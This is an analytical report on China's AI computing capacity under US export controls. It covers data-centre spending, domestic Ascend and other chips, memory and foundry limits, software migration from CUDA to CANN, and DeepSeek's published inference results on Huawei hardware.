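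American companies have increased their spending at least as fast. The largest spent more than $300 billion on data centres in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026). That is about six times the Chinese total in 2025 and seven times in 2026. The two American figures may not cover the same companies, but there is no sign in them that China is closing the gap. The doubling of Chinese spending in one year is weak evidence that denial of access caused it, because companies with free access to chips are more than doubling theirs.

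### Spending at home and abroad

Companies' capital spending totals combine spending in China with spending elsewhere, and the foreign part can be large. Around the start of 2025, ByteDance was planning a $614 million data centre in Shanxi province and $7 billion for access to Nvidia chips outside China, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop $614m AI data center in Shanxi province, China*. The $7 billion equals about a third of ByteDance's reported capital spending for that year, although some of the $7 billion may have been rent, which companies do not count as capital spending.

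In 2026 ByteDance was expanding both in China and abroad. Its most visible foreign project is a campus in Ceará, Brazil, estimated to cost $39 billion, which will start at 200 megawatts and grow to nearly a gigawatt (Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026)). It also planned to spend heavily in Thailand and Finland, according to UDN's *字節跳動獲296億美元貸款*.

In China, ByteDance held early talks with data-centre suppliers about 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind and solar power and a cold climate. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* puts the cost at up to 960 billion yuan, or about $144 billion, with delivery in early 2028. That estimate uses a rule of thumb of 160 billion yuan a gigawatt, and no contracts have been signed. The project would roughly double ByteDance's capacity in China, which SemiAnalysis expects to reach 5.3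 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

ByteDance leases almost all of its data-centre space in China, so landlords pay for the buildings and much of the investment appears in their accounts. One landlord, VNET, runs a campus in Ulanqab that ByteDance may use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) uses satellite data to estimate that the campus cost $8.4 billion and holds Huawei chips with the computing power of about 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the campus to triple in size by the third quarter of 2027.

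Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power (The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026)). These payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capital spending that quarter. Tencent recorded them in its operating cash flow, so they probably bought computing power that it will rent rather than own, and some of that may be abroad.

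Alibaba depends less on foreign sites. JPMorgan's analysts estimate that its overseas AI revenue is less than 10% of its cloud revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. But the plan it announced in September for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 relied partly on South-East Asia.

### Signs that denial raises investment at home

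Companies have named the risk of losing access as a reason for some of their spending. According to Feng, ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its enlarged 2026 budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly to follow Beijing's wishes. Liu writes in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that the company hoarded Nvidia chips in 2025 because it feared Washington would cut off supply. Both moves came before a ban, and the stockpile raised investment in China only by bringing purchases forward.

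The Chinese government is also paying for capacity. The National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, intends to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026). That averages 400 billion yuan a year, compared with the roughly 670 billion yuan that the four internet companies are expected to spend in 2026. The two amounts may overlap if the state total includes private projects.

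Baidu and Huawei have built clouds around their own chips. The market-research firm Frost & Sullivan puts their combined share of China's "GPU cloud" market at more than 70%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei*. Frost & Sullivan counts only cloud services on chips designed in China, which excludes Nvidia H100s rented out in the country. Baidu and Huawei were likely to lead a market defined this way because they both design accelerators and run clouds. The figure doesn't show how large this market is, or whether the two companies invested more than they would have if Nvidia's chips had been on sale.

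Baidu is investing in cloud infrastructure. In April 2025 it disclosed a training cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan. Revenue from the part that Baidu (2026) calls GPU cloud rose 191%. Customers were also paying more in advance and signing longer contracts, as they would if they feared a shortage.

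### Signs that a lack of chips holds it back

In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened its controls, Alibaba abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) reports that Alibaba blamed the controls, which it said "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. Alibaba may have had other reasons, and a foreign government was convenient to blame. The statement is good evidence that Alibaba expected less growth from its cloud, but any effect on its spending did not last, since it made the 380 billion yuan pledge a little over a year later.

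Chinese companies were short of chips by the middle of 2024. Lim reports that Kuaishou, a video platform, limited the number of people who could test its video generator, and that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance made corporate customers with heavy workloads wait. In November 2025 Tencent said that a chip shortage was slowing its cloud business, because it kept the chips it had for its own products. A year later its chief executive, Pony Ma, said that cloud revenue was growing faster partly because Tencent had allocated more computing power to outside customers. Tencent had added some of that power through domestic suppliers, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026).

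AI chips appear to be scarcer in China than floor space or electricity for data centres. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts of finished data centres in China, over 40% of the roughly 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, and 72% went to the United States, so China added about 14% as much. The comparison is rough because data centres also house ordinary servers, but China's capacity relative to America's is about three times as high for data centres as for AI computing power.

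Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than it had expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were in short supply. It also found, according to UDN, that a unit of computing power requires two to four times as much capital on domestic chips as on imported ones. VNET's campus cost about $68,000 per H100-equivalent, while a B300 server costs about $22,000 per H100-equivalent at the price outside China. The VNET figure includes buildings and cooling, so the true gap in hardware cost is smaller than threefold. Chinese capital spending still buys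 much less computing power per dollar when it goes on domestic chips, so the gap between the computing power that Chinese and American spending buys is larger than the sevenfold gap in spending.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China and uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Goldman's ratio holds there, Huawei would have spent 14% to 28% as much as SpaceX for that 7%.

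A single site is a poor measure of a country's capacity, especially when that capacity is widely spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that Chinese internet companies have so far shown little interest in building on the American scale, so some of the difference between Horinger and Colossus 2 may be a matter of choice. Chip supply is the more likely limit, because Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, and because Chinese builders can work fast. SemiAnalysis visited an 800-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia whose owner had finished 120 megawatts within a year.

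### The empty data centres of 2025

China had already tried building data centres ahead of demand. In 2023 and 2024 local officials, encouraged by the central government, rushed projects through, and state and private investors put in billions, expecting demand for rented chips to keep rising. Developers announced more than 500 projects and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle, according to local publications cited in an MIT Technology Review investigation, which TechRadar covered in *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*.

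Many of the projects were in central and western China, where electricity is cheap but the distance from users adds delay. Their owners had designed them to train large models, but demand was shifting towards inference. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, sped up that shift by matching a leading American model at lower cost. Some operators in Zhengzhou handed out vouchers for free computing, and others sold their chips.

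The 80% figure is an upper estimate from the local press, and nobody has published how the reporters defined idle. But it fits the low rents that small Chinese clouds charged in 2024. It also helps explain how large companies could ration their services while other companies' chips sat unused. A customer who needs thousands of linked chips near Shanghai cannot use a few hundred in Gansu instead, and the large clouds avoided hardware of doubtful origin.

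Demand caught up within about a year. By July 2026 China's technology companies were short of computing power, and Moonshot had pieced together capacity from several cloud providers to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. The spread of AI agents had raised demand. The delay in reaching an inland site matters less for agents that work for minutes at a time than for chatbots, which should have made some of the badly placed data centres more useful.

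Data centres stood partly empty in 2025 because their owners had chips but no customers, whereas those partly empty in 2026 have landlords whose customers cannot get enough chips. Figures for gigawatts built or yuan spent look the same in both cases, so they are a poor guide to whether denial has led to a working substitute for foreign clouds.

### Which plans came first

To attribute investment to limits on renting, one has to know which plans companies and the government had made before those limits.

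| Plan | Date | Limits on renting at the time |
|---|---|---|
| State programme to move data centres inland | February 2022 | None, and no chip controls either |
| Alibaba's 380 billion yuan | Early 2025 | None in force |
| ByteDance's increase of at least 25% | May 2026 | A warning from BIS, but no ban |
| Alibaba's 20 gigawatts and ByteDance's Ulanqab talks | September 2026 | Nvidia's reported 51% condition |
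| Alibaba's review of its targets | 19 November 2026 | The new US rule |

The November rule cannot have caused anything in the first four rows, though fear of such a rule may have contributed to the later ones. ByteDance opened its Ulanqab talks after Nvidia had begun to restrict its cloud partners' Chinese business, so it may have been preparing for tighter restrictions. But it was also planning its campuses in Brazil, Thailand and Finland, which would make little sense if it expected to lose all access to foreign chips.

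Growing demand explains more of the increase in investment than US controls do. Alibaba attributed the 60% rise in its September-quarter spending to faster expansion of capacity, more expensive chip components, extra ordinary processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). It did not list US controls, although they may have helped make components more expensive. Because prices rose, some of the increase bought no extra computing power, and ByteDance's larger budget also reflects rising memory costs. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the same quarter, according to Alibaba (2026), so it had ordinary commercial reasons to add capacity.

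The sales controls since 2022 probably lowered total investment in China while changing what companies bought. Without them, Alibaba and Tencent could have bought Nvidia's best chips for their data centres and would have had less reason to ration customers' access. Nobody has estimated how much the two companies would have spent. The controls also made domestic chips worth paying for, which is partly why Baidu's and Huawei's clouds grew.

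### What companies said after the rule

Companies have not yet reported any capital spending from after 16 November. The results that Tencent and Alibaba published on 18 and 19 November cover the quarter that ended in September, so the only evidence about the rule is what their managers told investors.

Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, attributed the decline to the end of large advance payments rather than to the rule (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026)). Its president, Martin Lau, said Tencent can still build data centres abroad for work that does not need GPUs but can no longer offer high-end GPUs there, although it might work with partners in some regions. Tencent also expects the rule to speed up Chinese companies' move to domestic chips and does not expect it to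 affect cloud revenue, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026).

By contrast, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in computing policy around the world could lead the company to lower its 20-gigawatt target and somewhat reduce its capital spending, while investing more actively in domestic chips and their supply chain (TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026)). Because the target is global, Alibaba could lower it by dropping sites in South-East Asia without building less in China. Wu called the assessment preliminary and gave no new figure.

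Wu also forecast that cloud revenue growth would slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% in the financial year that starts in April 2027, then return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028. Alibaba expects its own chip unit, T-Head, to supply most of its new AI chips by then, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Accounts of the call differ on when spending will peak. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba is moving past its heaviest investment, while 饶 and TMTPost report that spending will be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The second version fits better with Wu's plan to expand T-Head's supply.

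T-Head was already expanding when the rule gave Alibaba another reason to continue. T-Head presented its next chip in September and filed confidentially for a Hong Kong share listing earlier in November, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad. By a rough calculation, replacing all of it at the same cost per H100-equivalent as VNET's campus would take about $82 billion, most of a year's capital spending by the four internet companies. That would be a strain, but they could spread it over two or three years. At the campus's rate of power use, about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the replacement would need 2.2 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis counts about 20 gigawatts under construction or in planning in China, so space and electricity should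 not be the obstacle. The chips would be the hardest part, because the replacement would need nearly ten times as many Huawei processors as VNET has in Ulanqab.

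## What hardware Chinese users turn to instead

A Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips can turn to accelerators designed in China, weaker Nvidia chips that US rules still allow into the country, or Nvidia cards built for gaming PCs and workstations, but demand for each exceeds supply.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei is expected to make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million together, and Cambricon 300,000, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Counting smaller makers, the total could reach 3.5 million, with about 1 million of those made outside China. Demand is far above 5 million chips and could more than double in 2027.

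Chinese chipmakers trail Nvidia by more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the rated speed of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip 3.9 times. If the other Chinese makers' chips matched Huawei's average, all 3.5 million Chinese chips would provide about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of Nvidia's output.

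The demand figure also counts chips without accounting for their performance. Five million B300s would supply about as much computing power as 17 million H100s, while five million of Huawei's newest chips would supply about as much as 2.5 million. A shortfall of 1.5 million chips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which chips buyers wanted.

The word "chip" can mean either a finished processor or a die, one of the pieces of silicon inside it. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* repeats a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so if the Financial Times figure also counted dies, Huawei would be making only about 800,000 processors. Epoch AI's estimate and a Wall Street Journal report both give 1.5 million finished units, so the Financial Times probably meant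 processors.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. Replacing them would take all of Huawei's output for about 16 months at its 2026 rate, and its domestic customers already want everything it makes.

### Speed, memory and links

The best chip depends on the work. A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and must read the model from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. When a model is too big for one chip, the links between chips also matter, because the chips sharing the model must keep exchanging results.

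The table gives bandwidth and links in terabytes a second, and the link figure is the rate at which one chip can send data.

| Chip | Quantity for China in 2026 | Price | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Up about 20% by spring | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | About $20,000 (assumed) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Server rents for 66,000 yuan a month | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
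| Nvidia H200 | 600,000, held in Hong Kong | Server costs over $900,000 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | Several thousand | $11,400 | At most about 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Nvidia B300, for comparison | Banned from sale | Server costs $2.8 million | 3.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

The figures for the Ascend chips' quantities, speeds, bandwidth and links come from Epoch AI. The 0.8 for the 910C is calculated from Epoch AI's totals and overstates how well that chip compares with the H100. The 910C cannot work directly with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many new models use, so Epoch AI compared the two chips on 16-bit numbers. The 950 runs an 8-bit model at about 1,000 trillion operations a second. The 910C has to run the same model in 16-bit numbers, at about 780 trillion, and needs twice the memory to hold it.

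Huawei's 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C has two of about 665. Huawei probably made the dies smaller so that fewer would be lost to defects. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chipmaking, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

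Half of Huawei's units this year are the 950PR, which uses cheaper, slower memory and suits prefill. Epoch AI considers its closest Nvidia counterpart to be the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card. The 950DT has the same dies with faster memory, about as fast as an H100's, and suits decode. Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026.

Huawei connects more chips together to make up for each one being weaker. Nvidia's current rack joins 72 chips with the company's fastest links, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 across 16 racks. Huawei's next system is meant to join 8,192. More than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C "super-nodes" are in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), which reports on the company's own conference. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that chips clustered this way can match rivals'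 best, according to TechCentral.

That is partly true. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send at full speed at once, as can the 384 in a CloudMatrix, but those in the 8,192-chip system cannot. Each of its chips can push 1.0 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip then passes through shared connections that may be crowded. Performance will depend on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published measurements that would show this.

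Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But a B300 costs Chinese buyers about $350,000, including its share of the server. Even if the server doubled the cost of a 950DT, the 950DT would give them more of both per dollar.

The $20,000 figure may overstate the price of most Ascend chips. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, based on orders already placed. Spread over 1.5 million units, that averages $8,000 each. Either most units are much cheaper than the 950DT or the orders covered only part of the year's output. The article also reports that the 950PR's price rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4, a model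 tuned for Ascend chips, in April.

Comparable figures for the other Chinese designs are scarce. In September, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. That is a seller's description and gives no basis for comparing the chip with an Ascend.

### The Nvidia chips that US rules allow

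The H200 is the best chip that China could lawfully import in 2026, but Beijing has let few into the mainland. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. An eight-chip server cost about three times as much in China at the end of October as a year earlier. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 (Hürriyet Daily News), so the Hong Kong stock may be the last large batch for some time.

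*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that looser US rules cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first ratio is close to that between a B300 and an H20, and the second to that between a B300 and an H200. With the H200 unavailable, the gap for data-centre chips is again near 23.6 times.

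The H20 is no longer much help either. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card Nvidia had modified for China, according to the Institute for Progress. They apparently wanted to promote Chinese alternatives. H20s already in the country can still be rented, and their memory is as fast as a 950DT's, but they are slow at arithmetic.

Nvidia's new compliant product is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, and total Chinese orders exceed 6 million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia can make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027, and one source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of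 China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that about 1% of the orders will arrive in the next few months and 700,000 cards, or about 11%, by the end of 2027.

The 6 million figure overstates real demand, because customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have reason to order too much. The price is better evidence of demand, since buyers are paying $11,400 for a card that gives about 60% as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Epoch AI's figures imply for a 950DT. The card is also a poor choice for running a model spread over many chips, because it connects to other cards only through a computer's ordinary expansion slots, which are about a fifteenth as fast as a B300's links. Some buyers are probably paying extra to keep their CUDA code, and others cannot get an Ascend.

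### Gaming and workstation cards

Chinese companies have bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Most were the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 or the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card.

Epoch AI's figures give an upper limit on the computing power these cards add. The full RTX Pro 6000, which is not cut down for China, is about as fast as an Ascend 950 and has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. If all one million cards matched it, they would supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output. The real figure must be lower because most of the cards were weaker models.

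Companies use the Nvidia cards mainly for simpler work such as prefill. Huawei's 910C outperforms them in most respects, but much of the companies' own code runs only on Nvidia's CUDA software, which is also still easier to use. The resulting scarcity has raised prices far outside China as well. The RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, but Tom's Hardware found it at only three resellers, for at least $7,199. The price of the 6000D, which Nvidia has discontinued, has reportedly doubled in China.

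The Tom's Hardware article describes the cards as compliant with US controls, but Stockton writes that export limits apply to the RTX 5090. If Stockton is right, some of the million cards entered China illegally.

The purchases also seem to conflict with Chinese policy. In 2025 China's internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. A year later the 6000D was one of the three cards they bought most. Beijing must have relaxed the order or stopped enforcing it, presumably because Chinese factories could not supply enough replacements.

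### What Ascend rents show

If customers treat a Chinese chip as a substitute for an Nvidia one, its rent should rise towards the Nvidia chip's. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) recorded some movement of this kind in September 2026. Owners in east China asked 20,000 yuan a month for a server of Huawei's 910B4 chips that the tenant could move to another site, up from 19,000 at the start of the month. According to SMM, no 910B server had reached that price before. That is about $0.52 per chip-hour if the server holds eight chips. The same model cost 15,000 yuan a month through an online cloud, so the right to move the server added a third to the price.

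In a larger offer, the owner of 158 servers with 910C chips asked 66,000 yuan a month for each, close to the 69,000 quoted for an H800 server on a one-year lease. The H800 and H100 have the same rated arithmetic speed, and the 910C has about four-fifths of it. Per unit of speed, the 910C therefore cost about a fifth more than the H800 and nearly the same as the H100, whose servers averaged 82,500 yuan a month.

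Several things could explain such a price. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H800, so it can hold more of a large model. Renting Chinese chips also avoids the risk that a foreign supplier will withdraw support. Finally, the figure was an asking price, and nobody is known to have paid it.

The 910B rents are better evidence because they rose while H800 rents were falling, whereas a general shortage would have pushed both up. But the 5% increase is based on a handful of servers, and online prices for the same chips did not rise with it. Prices depended little on quality because tenants were paying for whatever server they could get immediately. Three grades of 910B rented online for the same 16,000 yuan, and customers got no discount for renting 64 servers. SMM attributes this to tight supply.

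These rents all predate the November rule, so they reflect the ban on sales and Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners. The first sign of the rule's effect would be a rise in rents for the 910C and the 950, the Chinese chips closest to what companies rented abroad.

### Memory and factories

The scarcest part of an Ascend chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makers build by stacking memory dies. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, before US controls on them took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026.

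Huawei is making 430,000 910Cs this year, using stockpiled memory and memory smuggled in 2025. About 80,000 of its 950DTs also use smuggled memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Its 750,000 950PRs use no HBM. The smuggling figures are guesses based on the sales of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects that in 2028 it will start processing 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025 (wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into dies). Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That is barely more than Huawei's total this year, because its foreign memory will have run out. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others will compete for the same HBM.

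The second limit is the capacity to make the processors themselves. The United States keeps the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last until 2030. SMIC also discards more faulty dies than TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to raise its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, but that would not help Huawei much while it lacks memory for the extra processors.

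Huawei is more optimistic, and expects its next chip, the 960, to be twice as fast and ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service. A faster chip would get more computing from each stack of memory, which is the best way around the shortage. But the target comes from Huawei, which sells the chip, and the 960 still depends on SMIC's existing process.

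### The new limit on foreign factories

Other Chinese designers used factories abroad instead of SMIC. Caixin reports that several were still using TSMC and Samsung, and these orders probably make up most of the 1 million chips from outside China. The third part of the November rule targets them.

Under a 2025 rule, a foreign chip factory must presume that a processor made on an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes the three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer approved or authorised by BIS can attest that the chip is below the limit. The factory can also package the chip outside China and the other restricted countries and count its transistors, or an approved packaging company can count them.

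The November rule removes the two routes based on counting if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or another listed country, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires a licence for such a chip wherever it is going, unless the designer is approved or authorised. According to Holland & Knight, only designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries can become authorised, so Chinese companies would need BIS to approve them individually.

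TSMC has paused some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checks that they comply, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The presumption covers chips made on 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars, so the effect reaches beyond AI.

At this year's rate, losing all 1 million foreign-made AI chips would cut China's supply from 3.5 million to 2.5 million. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that industry insiders expect some short-term disruption, depending on enforcement and Chinese factories' capacity. Designers that move their orders to China will need the same factory lines and memory as Huawei, so some of the chips they recover will replace chips Huawei would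 have made.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Developers usually write a model in a general tool such as PyTorch, which passes each step to small programs tuned for the chip. These programs are part of CUDA on Nvidia hardware and CANN on Huawei hardware. A team that switches has to replace any of these programs it wrote itself, check that the new ones give the same results, and work out again how to divide the model among chips with different memory and links.

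The last step, tuning, can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip with one serving program as with another. A company that moves its code to Ascend chips but doesn't tune it may get only a fraction of the chips' rated speed.

Huawei has made it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own Ascend chips. Earlier Ascend chips needed a programming style that was incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 has circuits that support the style used in Nvidia's CUDA, even though they take up room on a smaller die. Huawei has also published much of the code for CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, and is adapting common tools, including PyTorch, to Ascend. Its goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil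 China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

In 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". These faults do the most damage in training, where thousands of chips work in step for weeks and one failure can halt them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Large Ascend clusters also have a hardware risk, because they rely on optical connections that fail more often than the copper ones inside an Nvidia rack.

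DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known case. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

Losing access to Nvidia chips could improve Huawei's CANN software over time. Nvidia's CUDA software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it, and Chinese laboratories that have only Huawei chips will now do the same for CANN. Epoch AI thinks this process has begun but that CANN is years behind CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

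### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the program it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips, together with measurements from that afternoon's peak hours. The chips were 950DTs running its V4.1 Flash model. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives the results beside those of an unnamed rival chip:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
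| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Most of the industry thinks the rival is Nvidia's B200 or the related GB200. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* supports that guess, reporting that DeepSeek's code runs on "SM100" processors, Nvidia's label for that generation.

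On that assumption, the Ascend 950DT did better than its rating. It earned 37% as much as the rival, with about 22% of a B200's rated arithmetic performance and half its memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents therefore understate what a 950DT can do in this kind of work. Epoch AI, by contrast, judges that weak software probably makes Huawei's chips perform below their ratings.

The conditions suited the chip, partly because DeepSeek had tuned both the model and the program for Ascend over many months. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of that input, so it had to prefill only about 2,700 tokens per request. Most of the remaining work was decode, where the 950DT is least behind. The gap would probably be wider for a company that processes new documents with every request.

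Users would barely notice the difference in speed, but it would affect the chip owner's revenue. An Ascend gives cheaper answers only if it costs less than 37% as much to buy and run as the rival chip. At Epoch AI's prices it would cost half as much as a B300, so its answers would cost more than Nvidia's in an open market. In China, where a B300 costs many times more, the Ascend's answers would be much cheaper. DeepSeek did not disclose what it paid for chips, power or upkeep, and Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that the real costs can't be compared without those figures.

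By publishing the program, DeepSeek has made switching cheaper for other companies, at least those that want to serve its models. Small companies gain most, because they would otherwise have to spend as much on tuning as a large company does. DeepSeek itself still uses Nvidia chips, and its program runs on both makers' chips.

### The American warning about Ascend

Buyers of Ascend chips outside China also have to consider US law. On 13 May 2025, BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it replaced the second statement with a milder warning about the risks, but it kept the legal guidance the statement was based on.

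The guidance rests on General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, move or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it. BIS reasons that Chinese companies designed their advanced chips with American software or made them on machines that depend on American technology. If so, the chips would need a US licence, which Huawei did not have. BIS said this probably applies to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company that uses these chips without permission risks fines, prosecution and losing its own access to American goods.

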